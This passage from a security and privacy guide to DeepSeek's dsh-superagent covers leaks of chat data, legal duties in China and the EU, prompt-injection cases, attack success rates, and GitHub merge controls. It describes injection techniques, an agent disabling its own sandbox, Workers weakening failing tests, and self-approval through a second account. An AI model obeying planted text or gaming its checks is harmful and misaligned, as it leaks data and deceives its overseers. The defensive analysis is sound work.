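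The agent may have kept message text even if its list of records is empty, because the session in which it assessed the messages has its own history, which may include the ones it rejected. A team can check by posting a made-up word in a test chat, waiting for the agent to assess it, and searching the database, session files and logs for that word.

### Neighbouring messages and old tasks

DeepSeek's design also gives the model neighbouring messages for context. 李 explains that this avoids separate tool calls for information the model will probably need.

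The model can therefore receive messages that would not have passed the filter on their own. If the next message is "Jonas is off sick, so ask Mei", information about Jonas's health may go to the model with the bug report. 李's account describes the filter and the added context separately, so it is unclear whether excluding one person's messages also keeps them out of the added context. A team that uses such an exclusion should check.

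Text from an old task can reach a new one through linked identifiers. Each message, thread and Worker session has an identifier, and each item the model retrieves contains the identifiers of related items. The model can go from a new message to its thread, then to the Worker that handled it, and then to a code review on GitHub. This process, which 李 calls chained recall, lets the Router recover the background of an old task without keeping every detail in its working memory.

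The Router could also follow the same links back into a private chat and reveal what was said there. Months later, Ben asks in the company-wide engineering chat why the export code changed. The Router follows the links and replies that Nordlicht had threatened to cancel. Ben is an allowed user and has asked a reasonable question, but he was never in the chat where his colleagues discussed the contract. To prevent this, the system would have to check at every link whether everyone who will see the answer is allowed to see the source. 李 does not mention such a check.

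DeepSeek wants people to experience one continuous agent, so that they don't have to think about which session has which information. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) describes the Router as maintaining "shared context". This is convenient for a team that shares everything anyway, but in a company with confidential chats it brings together information that people had deliberately kept separate.

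A larger team might need several Router sessions, and DeepSeek notes that splitting the Router weakens continuity between the parts. This separation can help protect privacy. A company could run one installation for its open engineering chats and another for a confidential project, each with its own database and Feishu app.

### Storage on the team's side

According to 爱范儿, the division between cloud and device relies on a small program on the user's device that takes commands from the cloud and returns the results. If the device goes offline, work can continue when it reconnects.

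A file's contents can leave the device even if the file stays there. When the agent reads a customer list to reproduce a bug, the small program has to send back the relevant text. The database of session records may then keep that text even if someone later deletes the original file.

The public code lacks this separation, so its records most likely sit on the machine that runs the prototype. The Leiphone trial supports this for some records, since the tester could inspect the prototype's database, but it doesn't show how much chat text those records contain or when the prototype deletes them.

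*DeepSeek Bot来了！民间版，DSH装个插件就能用* (鱼羊, 2026) describes DeepSeek-Bot, an unofficial plugin for the same software. The plugin gives each bot a long-term memory in text files and adds a memory shared by the team. After every turn of a conversation, a model decides what to save, update or delete. The data stays in two folders on the user's computer, and uninstalling the plugin does not remove it. dsh-superagent may store its data differently, but a team that stops using it should look for leftover session files and backups before assuming the chat text is gone.

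### Running the agent and running the model

When a company runs dsh-superagent on its own server, that server holds the program, the settings and probably the session records. But each time the agent needs a decision, it sends the model a prompt containing the relevant chat text. If another company runs the model, that company receives the prompt.

DeepSeek describes models, sessions and storage in DeepSeek Harness as plugins that users can replace. According to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, a page in an index of AI agents, users can supply their own API key, the credential that gives a program access to a provider's models. 鱼羊 reports that DeepSeek-Bot can use any model its owner connects. Since dsh-superagent runs on DeepSeek Harness, it can probably use other companies' models too, or one running on the team's own hardware. The Leiphone trial confirms only that it works with two DeepSeek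 models.

Many teams will probably use DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily Harness users on its official API as of 4 November, according to Amplifying.

The Router reads the most chat text and can often use a lighter model. As a compromise, a team could run a small open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own server for the Router and pay for a stronger model for the Workers. If the Router's model also does the assessing, messages that lead to no work would stay on the team's server. The Workers' provider would still receive the threads for accepted tasks, including any neighbouring messages.

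DeepSeek's 2025 privacy policy stated that the company stored personal data in China. Its API also caches repeated parts of prompts on disk, which makes later requests cheaper. When DeepSeek introduced the cache in 2024, it said it normally cleared unused entries within hours or days, but that period applies only to the cache. Before connecting a chat, a company needs to check the terms for its own API account on where DeepSeek stores prompts, how long it keeps them and whether it may train models on them.

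Regulators have examined DeepSeek mainly as a consumer app, but two of their cases also matter to API customers. In one, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped these transfers that month. An API customer should therefore ask which subcontractors receive prompts, as well as where the main servers are.

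In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as unlawful content. She concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data was protected in China at a level equivalent to the EU's. The same concern applies to personal data in an API prompt, where the legal duty is clearer because the employer itself sends the data to DeepSeek and has to justify the transfer.

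### From a private chat to a public pull request

The agent's normal output can also carry chat text to a wider audience. To explain a fix, a Worker might write "Fixes the export crash reported by Nordlicht" in the pull request. It might name the branch after the customer, or copy Helga Brandt's details into a test because the crash occurs only with her record. The company's other developers would see this in a private repository, and anyone could see it in a public one.

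A pull request in a public repository is visible as soon as the agent opens it, so a review before merging comes too late to protect the information. Editing the description does not recall the emails GitHub has already sent to people following the repository, and others may have copied the branch.

Security bugs are particularly awkward because colleagues might discuss a vulnerability privately to get a fix out before attackers learn of it. An agent with a policy of silently fixing bugs could reproduce the vulnerability and publish the fix, along with a test that shows exactly how to trigger it. This could happen even if the agent followed its policy and wrote good code. A team with a public repository should therefore exclude security chats or send such work to a private repository first.

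字母榜 compares DeepSeek's agent with Anthropic's Claude Duet, an assistant that reads a user's email and calendar. Duet can draft a reply on its own but needs approval before sending it. A similar approval step before dsh-superagent opens a public pull request would give someone a chance to remove a customer's name, but it would also take up some of the human attention DeepSeek wants to save.

Several 2025 experiments tested whether agents keep information in the setting where it belongs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) gave agents tasks on simulated websites, including a code-hosting site, along with private information that the tasks did not require. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models sometimes used that information. Privacy instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This experiment is the closest of the group to a Worker writing a pull request, because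 nobody was trying to trick the agent.

Explicit instructions also failed to prevent leaks in *MAGPIE*, by Juneja and colleagues (2025). They built 200 tasks in which several agents had to cooperate while each held private information. Even when told not to reveal it, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%. The researchers made the private information relevant to the tasks, so these rates are probably higher than a team would see with ordinary bug reports.

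*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested models with long-term memory. It gave them profiles of invented people, each with more than 100 facts, and set tasks for which some facts were necessary and others inappropriate to share. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and reached 25.1% when the same prompt was run five times. A Router that handles requests for months has many chances to leak information, so a short trial without a leak is weak evidence that it won't leak later.

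None of these teams tested dsh-superagent or its current models, and newer models may do better. A company can run its own test by putting an invented customer's name in bug reports in a private chat and asking the agent to fix the bugs in a private test repository. It can then search the descriptions, branches, commits and tests for the name. It should repeat the test many times and use a different chat to ask the agent about the fixes.

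### A team in China

A company in Hangzhou uses Feishu, runs the agent on its own server and sends prompts to DeepSeek's API. If all the processing stays in China, the rules on sending personal information abroad do not apply to the API. The Personal Information Protection Law still requires the company to tell people what kinds of personal information it processes, why and how it processes them, and how long it keeps the information. The documentation reportedly gives no retention period, so the company has to choose one and make sure the agent's storage follows it.

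The company also needs a legal basis. The law lets employers process information without consent when this is necessary for managing staff under properly adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Fixing export bugs is hard to describe as managing staff, so relying on this ground for every message in every chat would be risky. The company could instead ask for consent, but consent must be voluntary and employees can withdraw it. It would be easier to believe that consent was voluntary if the agent read only a separate bug-report chat that people could choose to use.

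Helga Brandt is not an employee, so workplace rules cannot justify processing her details. The simplest solution is to leave her name out of the bug report. If the agent puts it in a public pull request, the company generally needs her separate consent, because the law is stricter about making personal information public. Posting it on GitHub may also send the information outside China, even though using the model does not.

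An employer that uses DeepSeek's API is normally entrusting the processing to another company. The two companies must agree on the purpose, duration and method of the processing, and the employer must supervise it. The law also requires an impact assessment beforehand. If managers later want to use the agent's records to see who reports the most bugs or answers slowly, that is a new purpose and needs a new justification.

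### A team in the EU

A company in Berlin with the same setup may send personal data to China twice, once through Feishu and again through DeepSeek's API. Using Lark, the international version of Feishu, might avoid the first transfer, depending on where the company's account stores its data. Nous Research's Hermes can connect to either service, but the reports on dsh-superagent mention only Feishu.

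Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer would probably rely on its legitimate interests. It would have to show that the processing is necessary and that employees' interests do not outweigh its own. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse. If the team can get its bugs fixed with a Feishu permission that covers only messages mentioning the agent, the employer will struggle to show that it needs one covering every message. Reading everything in one clearly labelled bug-report chat is easier to defend.

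The company has to tell employees about the agent before it starts reading their chats. The notice has to explain the purpose and legal basis, identify the recipients or types of recipient, describe any transfers outside the EU, and give the retention period or how the company will decide on one. Saying only that "an AI assistant is in this chat" would be too vague. The company also has to inform customers whose details appear in the chat, unless an exception applies.

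The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar question in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer had read an employee's messages on a work account. The Court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring was. Employees' messages are just as exposed if managers can search dsh-superagent's records, even though a team using the agent wants to find bugs rather than check on a worker.

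Continuous reading of staff chats will often require a data protection impact assessment, because it systematically monitors people who depend on their employer. In Germany, a works council, where one exists, also has a say before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. German courts look at what the technology can do, so the council still has a say even if the employer promises not to use it for monitoring.

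To use the API, the company needs a contract governing how DeepSeek processes data on its behalf and a valid basis for transferring that data to China. The European Commission has not recognized China's data protection as adequate, so companies usually rely on contract terms approved by the Commission, called standard contractual clauses. They must also assess whether Chinese law would prevent DeepSeek from honouring those terms. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, partly because TikTok had not shown that European users' data received protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed it. Running the model on a server in the EU would avoid the API transfer, but the company would still need to justify reading the chats.

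## Instructions hidden in messages, comments and documents

An agent can leak a customer's name by accident, but someone can also plant text where the agent will read it to make it leak data or damage code. The main reported safeguard is that the host enforces the lists and rules. Pogorelec reports that a message, comment or quoted document therefore cannot expand what the agent may do.

### What the host can guarantee

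This safeguard is strongest at establishing who sent a message. A language model, like a person at a help desk, may give in to someone who sounds senior and desperate. The host only compares an account with a list, so a stranger's claim that the chief executive has approved the request doesn't change the result. Repeating the request doesn't change it either, if the check is correct.

The check on who can start the agent has to be correct. Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, describes a mistake in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude on GitHub. The code trusted any account whose name marked it as a bot, on the assumption that administrators had approved every bot, but outsiders can create bots too. Only one of the software's two modes also checked that the sender was human. Anthropic's example settings for sorting bug reports also let anyone start the agent.

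dsh-superagent is stricter about bots by default, since it never accepts their messages as requests. But the timing fault that 雷峰网 found was also in the host's checks. That fault made the host discard legitimate requests. A different mistake could make it accept illegitimate ones.

### When the request is genuine and the text is not

Suppose Ana, an allowed user, asks the agent to fix a bug reported in a public repository. A stranger wrote the report and included instructions for the agent to do something else. The host checks Ana's account and correctly accepts her request. The Worker then reads the report, which it needs to fix the bug. Nobody's permissions have changed, but the stranger's text is now in the working memory of a session that can use the agent's permissions.

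This is the confused deputy problem, and it is harder to detect here than a stolen account because Ana is who she appears to be. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a directory that also held the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the bills, using a permission it already had for a purpose its owner never intended.

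Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler a specific permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write the output with the user's authority. This is difficult with a language model because the instruction and the material to work on arrive together. The request and the attacker's text "are the same kind of tokens", according to lecture slides from UT Austin. The host can label the bug report as untrusted, but nothing forces the model to act on the label.

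Antipov (2026), in *DeepSeek показала ИИ-диспетчера*, reports from the prototype's documentation that a Worker runs commands as the operating-system user, without separate confirmation. A misled Worker could therefore normally read whatever that user can read, including any passwords or keys in the user's files. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* warns that, in DeepSeek Harness, the agent may execute commands embedded in content even if they conflict with its task.

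### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Planted text can cause a leak when an agent has access to private data, reads text from people it should not trust, and can send information somewhere an attacker will see it. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

A demonstration from May 2025 had all three. The security firm Invariant tested an agent that used GitHub's MCP server, a connector that lets agents work with GitHub. As PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* explains, the agent had all of its user's GitHub permissions. After reading planted text, it put data from a private repository into a pull request in a public one. *Exfil through an approved tool* adds that a list of permitted tools would not have prevented this, because the user had legitimately allowed the tool for opening pull requests. Invariant attributed the fault to how agent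 systems combine these abilities, not to the connector's code. PolicyLayer proposes limiting the agent to the repositories each task needs and requiring approval before it moves anything from a private place to a public one.

A normal installation of dsh-superagent can easily have the same combination:

| Part of the combination | Where it comes from | How a team could reduce it | What that costs |
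|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Private code, team chats, keys on the machine | Run the agent on a separate machine without keys, and keep it out of confidential chats | The agent has less context |
| Untrusted text | Bug reports, comments, web pages, documentation for outside software | Hide text by outsiders | A colleague has to restate outsiders' bug reports |
| A way out | Pull requests, replies, the network | Block most network access and approve public pull requests before they appear | Some downloads fail, and people wait longer |

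The prototype serves only one repository. If its credentials also covered only that repository, the GitHub leak would be harder to repeat. But Feishu gives the prototype a second source of private data, and if the repository is public, a pull request can expose that data.

A private repository keeps out strangers' comments, but untrusted text can still arrive when a colleague pastes in a customer's email or a Worker looks up an outside package's documentation. Such text can even come from a well-known company. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had sought local data by sending prompts to AI agents, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop.

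An attacker can sabotage the code by planting text that leads the Worker to write a harmful change. This doesn't require access to private data or a separate way to send data out, so the main protection is review before merging.

### GitHub Copilot and Cline

The case closest to Ana's involved Copilot, the coding agent GitHub released in preview in May 2025. According to *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, the attacker only had to write a feature request reasonable enough for a maintainer to assign to the agent, which anyone could do in a public repository. The maintainer could not see the malicious text in the request when assigning it, even by retrieving the raw content from GitHub.

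Copilot's agent could change code, and Khan found a way to use that ability to reach the repository's secrets, such as stored passwords and keys. He classified one of the three underlying weaknesses as a gap between the time of check and the time of use, meaning that what someone approves can differ from what the program later acts on. Giving the agent exactly the text that the maintainer saw would fix that weakness, but not the other two. Even if Ana could see all the text, she might not read a long report closely enough to notice one odd paragraph.

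Khan demonstrated the Copilot attack, but a case in February 2026 did real damage. Cline, an open-source coding agent, used another AI agent to sort its incoming bug reports, and any GitHub user could trigger that agent by filing a report. The sorting agent could run commands, and it shared stored build files with a separate job that held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan found this weakness and published it. About a week later, an attacker used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking them. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Khan concluded that the attacker had obtained the credential through this weakness.

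Cline removed the sorting agent, revoked the credential and switched to a publishing method that doesn't need a long-lived one. Canyon Road, which makes security software for agents, proposes stricter limits for any agent that sorts bug reports: no publishing credentials, no package managers and no network access except to GitHub. These limits would barely hinder such an agent, which only needs to read and label reports. But they would stop much of a dsh-superagent Worker's work, because a Worker has to run tests and often install packages.

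### How often planted text succeeds

The most relevant measurements come from Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026), which tested the software that dsh-superagent runs on. The lab gave an agent harmless tasks, such as summarizing a web page, and planted instructions in the material for those tasks. It combined 16 kinds of material, including chat messages and code comments, with 35 attack goals, and presented each combination both as plain text and as a file, making 1,120 cases. It ran each case with a plainly worded instruction and with 12 disguised versions, for 14,560 runs. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without added protections, and the lab simulated the tools for sensitive actions such as sending email and running commands.

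The planted instruction fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs according to fixed rules, and in 5.3% according to a model that judged the results. For three of the 35 goals, the agent only had to produce certain text, and it did so in 35.7% of runs. For the other 32, it usually had to use a sensitive tool with the right details, and the instruction succeeded in 2.5% of runs. The three easier goals account for about 9% of the runs but more than half of the successes. The 2.5% rate is more relevant than the overall average for a team worried about commands and leaks.

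Wording and format strongly affected how often the instructions succeeded. Presenting the instruction as the last step of a finished task raised the rate in plain text from 5.7% to 17.0%. Instructions in hidden Unicode characters never worked in plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs with files. A team that tests its agent only by pasting suspicious sentences into a chat would miss these attacks.

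The lab chose its attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the agent's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences covered attempts to make models break their own rules as well as prompt injection, so this is not an estimate for coding agents. But it does mean that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

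Attackers can also try again. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%, and at the 2.5% rate that Tencent measured for goals involving tools, it would be 92%.

An agent that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones, so real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's November 2025 results for its model Claude Opus 4.5, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and these figures don't apply to DeepSeek's models. Still, assuming independence probably overstates how fast the risk grows, while a single-attempt figure understates the risk to an agent that strangers can write to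 every day.

### What the defences can and cannot do

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood. Most of the defences a team can add itself reduce the damage.

| Defence | In the public code? | What planted text could still do |
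|---|---|---|
| The host checks who may start work | Yes | Influence work that an allowed user started |
| Each task has its own session and directory | Yes | Misuse anything the affected Worker can reach |
| A list of forbidden commands | Yes | Reach a forbidden program in another way |
| The Router has no terminal | No | Mislead a Worker, which needs one |
| A person confirms each command | No | Get past someone who approves out of habit |
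| Credentials cover only what the task needs | The team chooses the credentials | Misuse the access that remains |
| The agent sees only text by trusted authors | No report of it | Arrive in material that a trusted author pasted |
| Untrusted text cannot choose actions | No report of it | Supply false information |

Separate sessions keep text planted in one bug report from reaching the Workers handling other bugs. They protect less once a Worker has been misled, because Workers running as the same operating-system user can normally change each other's files. Antipov reports that DeepSeek's developers do not consider the separate directories or the list of forbidden commands a security boundary.

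The planted text may also spread through the Router. A Worker's report could quote it, and the Router keeps information from many tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, using attacks that included poisoned memory. Removing the Router's terminal, as DeepSeek's article suggests, would stop such text from making the Router run commands, but the Router could still pass bad instructions to a Worker.

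Running DeepSeek Harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges, as DeepSeek recommends, limits the damage more reliably. This protects files outside it, but a misled Worker could still send out whatever is inside. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's own systems for weaknesses, therefore considers limits on network access mandatory, along with a block on writing files outside the agent's workspace.

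Narrow credentials help for a similar reason, but they can allow more than they appear to. The developers of Airut, a system for running coding agents, report in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that limiting an agent's permissions through a GitHub App still left a way to send data to other repositories. Their fix runs outside the agent and checks the destination of every such request.

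Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents on repositories, is designed for the possibility that planted text has already misled the agent (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). GitHub's diagram shows an agent with read-only permissions, a firewall, and a separate program that keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. A dsh-superagent Worker, by contrast, can submit changes and open pull requests itself.

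Agentic Workflows can also hide text from the agent based on who wrote it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a team can set the minimum integrity level to "approved", which covers text by owners, members and collaborators. The agent would then never see the stranger's bug report, so Ana would have to describe the bug in her own words. That takes a few minutes and removes most of the danger, unless she copies the planted paragraph. In a private repository, GitHub treats everything as approved, so the filter doesn't block a customer's email that someone has pasted in.

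### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Other designs let the agent read untrusted text but restrict what that text can affect. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from, and checks that information against security rules before every action. An instruction in an email can change the contents of a summary but cannot add a step that forwards the inbox.

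In a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with this guarantee, while an unprotected system completed 84%. The loss is modest, but the method suits office tasks better than code repairs. Someone who asks for a meeting summary can usually specify the steps beforehand, but a Worker often discovers what to do next by reading the bug report, the code and the test results. The Worker also writes code that the tests will run, so untrusted text may cause harm even if it can affect only the contents of the fix. DeepSeek's design gives the same Worker the untrusted text and a full set of tools, which is the arrangement CaMeL avoids.

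A simpler method is to block certain actions, such as reading passwords or uploading data to unknown addresses, once the agent has read untrusted text. *Read the web, lose the shell* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a program that the small company Workloft uses for this. In a replay of recorded actions, the program stopped 31 of 32 planted actions, while the company's older protections stopped 6. The new program blocked none of 50 legitimate actions from sessions that had read untrusted text.

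The company adjusted the rules using the same records it tested them on, so the result probably makes them look better than they are, and nobody was adapting attacks to get around the rules. Zero mistakes in 50 is also consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. Still, the approach would suit dsh-superagent better than CaMeL, because a Worker could keep its normal way of working and lose only a few dangerous actions. The rules would apply to almost everything the Worker did, since most tasks start with somebody's message.

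### Audits and reported vulnerabilities

As of early December 2026, dsh-superagent had no known published audit and no known CVE entry, the standard public record of a software vulnerability. The prototype was only five weeks old, so the lack of either is weak evidence that it is safe. Users may also have reported problems on GitHub that nobody has covered elsewhere.

Researchers have found serious flaws in DeepSeek Harness, the software underneath dsh-superagent. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes one that the security firm OX reported, CVE-2026-82533. DeepSeek Harness runs commands in a sandbox, which prevents an agent from changing files outside its workspace. Planted text could prompt the agent to turn the sandbox off without anyone's approval. VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out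 of 10. DeepSeek fixed the flaw on 27 August, two months before it released dsh-superagent.

This flaw let text expand what an agent could do, which the host in dsh-superagent is supposed to prevent. The flaw arose because the agent could reach the controls for its own restrictions. The lists and rules in dsh-superagent need protection from the Workers for the same reason. Even when the sandbox worked, it restricted neither reading files nor using the network, so it could not have stopped a Worker from reading a key and sending it elsewhere.

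The same weak check also exposed some installations to outside attack. 凤凰网's *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (2026) reported that the Chinese security company QiAnXin had issued a warning on 25 August, apparently about this check. If a team had made the management interface reachable from the internet, an attacker could run commands on the team's server without a key. QiAnXin had seen no attacks using the flaw. A week later, 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* (2026) reported that the software's strictest security setting was ineffective and that an installed plugin could read the user's API key.

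The fix for CVE-2026-82533 is in DeepSeek Harness 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later. A team that had DeepSeek Harness before adding dsh-superagent should check which version it is running.

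## What the agent can change in the repository and who merges it

A Worker can write bad code because someone planted instructions or because it misunderstood a bug. Whether that code reaches users depends on what the agent's GitHub account is allowed to do and who merges its work. To open a pull request, the agent needs an account, a credential that lets a program act as that account, and a working directory with a copy of the code.

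### The account and its credential

Press coverage of the release does not list the GitHub permissions requested in the setup guide, but on GitHub an account needs write access to create a branch in a team's repository. According to the documentation for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, opening pull requests also requires write access, and the team must authorize Kiro's GitHub app for each repository.

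GitHub has no separate permission for merging. Unless the team has set extra rules, an agent whose credential has write access can merge its own pull requests or change the main branch directly.

A team could avoid this by giving the agent's account read-only access. The agent would then propose changes from its own copy of the repository, as outside contributors do. It is unclear whether the prototype supports this.

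The prototype may also need a broader credential because of how it receives work. It checks GitHub's notifications every minute, and according to GitHub's documentation, that interface has accepted only the older "classic" access tokens. A classic token with access to private code works in every repository its account can reach, whereas a newer token can be restricted to one. Unless the prototype uses a second credential for code, the team has to limit the account, by creating one for the agent and adding it only to the repository it works on.

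A separate account also makes it clear which changes the agent made. If Ana lends the agent her token, GitHub shows the agent's changes as hers, and the agent can do whatever she can in her other projects.

The team can withhold a token's permission to change the repository's workflow files, which define its automated checks. This permission is particularly powerful, and GitHub rejects any push that changes those files if the token lacks it. The limit does not apply to pushes made with SSH keys, which are also common.

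### Working directories

Each task has its own working directory, so two Workers can edit the same file without overwriting each other's changes. A conflict may appear only later, when two pull requests that each pass their tests break the program once both are merged. GitHub can require a branch to include the latest main code before merging, so that the tests run on the combined code.

The directories do much less to isolate Workers from the machine. The DeepSeek Harness sandbox has the gaps already described, and Verdent, a coding-tool company, notes in its guide to the software that the default mode also does not stop the agent from seeing other running programs. dsh-superagent may use different settings, but a team should not assume that its Workers are more restricted.

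Some changes in a working directory never appear in a pull request. *Workspace trust*, Docker's guide to its sandboxes for agents, lists Git hooks among the files an agent can modify. Git, the program that records a project's history, runs these small scripts automatically at certain moments, such as when someone saves a change, but doesn't upload them with the code. If a colleague opened a Worker's directory to finish a fix by hand, a hook left there could run with the colleague's permissions, even though the pull request looked harmless. Downloading the branch from GitHub into a fresh directory is safer.

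### The "Delivery requirements" prompt

Auto-merge is a GitHub setting that merges a pull request once its required checks and reviews are complete. Pogorelec reports that a prompt called "Delivery requirements" controls how the agent uses auto-merge, and that the host adds no merge logic. By default, the agent does not turn on auto-merge under its own account, and people merge pull requests unless the prompt names another account to do it.

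This default exists because GitHub credits an automatic merge to whoever enabled it. If Ana turns it on, she is listed in the history as the one who merged the change, even if the merge happens while she is asleep. If the agent turned it on, the agent would be listed instead. Having Ana's name there helps colleagues find someone to ask about the change, though it doesn't prove that she read the code.

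The host enforces who may ask for work, but it relies on the model to follow a written instruction about merging. If the model doesn't follow that instruction, the host won't stop the merge, so any firm limit has to be set in GitHub.

Naming another account for merging can weaken those limits if a Worker can use that account's credential. GitHub does not let the author of a pull request approve it, but it treats two accounts as two users even if one program controls both. The Worker could then write a change under one account and approve it under the other.

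### If the model misreads the instruction

Suppose the team's prompt lets a merging account merge documentation changes without asking anyone. A Worker corrects the installation guide and also edits the script it describes. It treats the whole change as documentation and tries to have it merged. A person might make the same mistake, because the prompt doesn't cover changes that mix documentation and code.

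*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how incomplete instructions can lead agents that operate real systems to take actions they shouldn't.

What happens next depends on branch protection, a set of GitHub rules that a change must satisfy before it can enter the main code:

| Rules on the main branch | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | The script changes immediately |
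| Automated checks must pass | The script changes once the tests pass |
| One person must also approve | The change waits for an approval |
| The script's code owner must also approve | The change waits for someone responsible for the script |
| Any of these, but the merging account is exempt | The script can change immediately |

A file in the repository lists the code owners, who are the people or teams responsible for particular parts of the code. GitHub reads that file from the branch that will receive the change, so a Worker cannot avoid needing an owner's approval by removing that owner in the same pull request.

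GitHub's older form of branch protection exempts administrators by default (the last row), so neither the agent's account nor the merging account should be an administrator. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan have no branch protection. A small team with such a repository would have to rely on the prompt, pay for a higher plan or keep the agent's account read-only.

Required checks are also weaker than they appear. A Worker can edit the tests that its own code must pass, and in Leiphone's trial every pull request changed a test file as well as the faulty file. Adding a test for a fixed bug is good practice, but a Worker could also weaken a failing test to make it pass. Any account with write access can also report that a check has passed, unless the team sets GitHub to accept that result from only one source.

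The agent can also change a pull request after someone has approved it. Suppose Ben approves a pull request with auto-merge on, and Ana then comments, "Can you rename the button as well?" The comment goes directly to the Worker, which adds another change. GitHub keeps auto-merge on when the new change comes from an account with write access, and Ben's approval normally still counts, so the pull request could merge with code that nobody has read. A team can prevent this by having GitHub dismiss approvals after every new change.

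### What runs before anyone merges

Proposed code often runs before anyone has reviewed it. Many teams use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated checks when someone pushes a branch or opens a pull request. These checks typically install the project's packages and run its tests, including whatever the branch has changed.

Some checks need secrets, such as the password to a test database. If a test fails, a Worker might add a line that prints all the program's settings to find the cause, and the next check would print the password too. GitHub hides exact copies of a secret in its logs, but it may miss one that the program has encoded or split across lines. In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account could read those logs.

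Nobody attacked the agent in this example. Someone who had misled a Worker could also make the test code send the password to an outside server. If the Worker could change workflow files, it could also write a new check that requests other secrets stored for the repository. Running the Worker in a container would not prevent this, since the checks run on a different machine.

GitHub restricts pull requests from forks (copies of a repository) much more than those from branches inside the repository. By default, checks on a fork's pull request receive no secrets, and in a public repository a maintainer must approve the checks for a first-time contributor. If the agent's account can create branches inside the repository, its code normally gets the same treatment as a colleague's.

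The team can keep important secrets out of those checks. GitHub lets the team store secrets in an "environment" and release them only to jobs running on the main branch. A publishing password stored this way would be unavailable to unmerged code. The team can also require a person's approval before each job receives the secrets, although for private repositories this option needs GitHub's Enterprise plan. Where a service supports it, the team can replace stored passwords with short-lived credentials that GitHub requests for a single job.

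A team that makes the agent work from a copy of the repository still has to look for workflows that use the `pull_request_target` trigger. This trigger gives workflows run on outside pull requests access to secrets, which is useful for simple jobs such as adding labels. Since a change GitHub made in December 2025, the trigger always uses the workflow file from the repository's default branch, so an outdated workflow on another branch no longer runs. But a current workflow that downloads and runs the proposed code can still expose the secrets.

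Running checks on a company's own machines adds another risk, because those machines may keep files from earlier jobs and have access to the internal network, whereas GitHub's machines are normally new for each job. The agent's checks should run on a machine without access to the internal network.

### GitHub's Copilot coding agent

GitHub has built several of these restrictions into its Copilot coding agent. The comparison uses Copilot's default behaviour, as described in GitHub's 2025 documentation, and assumes that dsh-superagent works from branches in the team's repository.

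| | Copilot coding agent | dsh-superagent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give it work | People with write access | Allowed users and anyone in an opened scope |
| Where it can push code | One branch for each task | Wherever its account has permission |
| When automated checks run | After someone with write access approves them | Normally as soon as it pushes code |
| Can the requester give the required approval? | No | Yes, if the requester has write access |
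| Who merges | A person | A person, unless the prompt names another account |

The rule on approvals matters most in a small team. If Ana writes a fix herself, GitHub does not count her approval, so requiring one approval means two people have seen the code. If she asks dsh-superagent for the fix, the agent's account is the author, so Ana can approve the change without anyone else reading it. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval. A team using dsh-superagent could require two approvals instead, but this would also slow down changes that people write.

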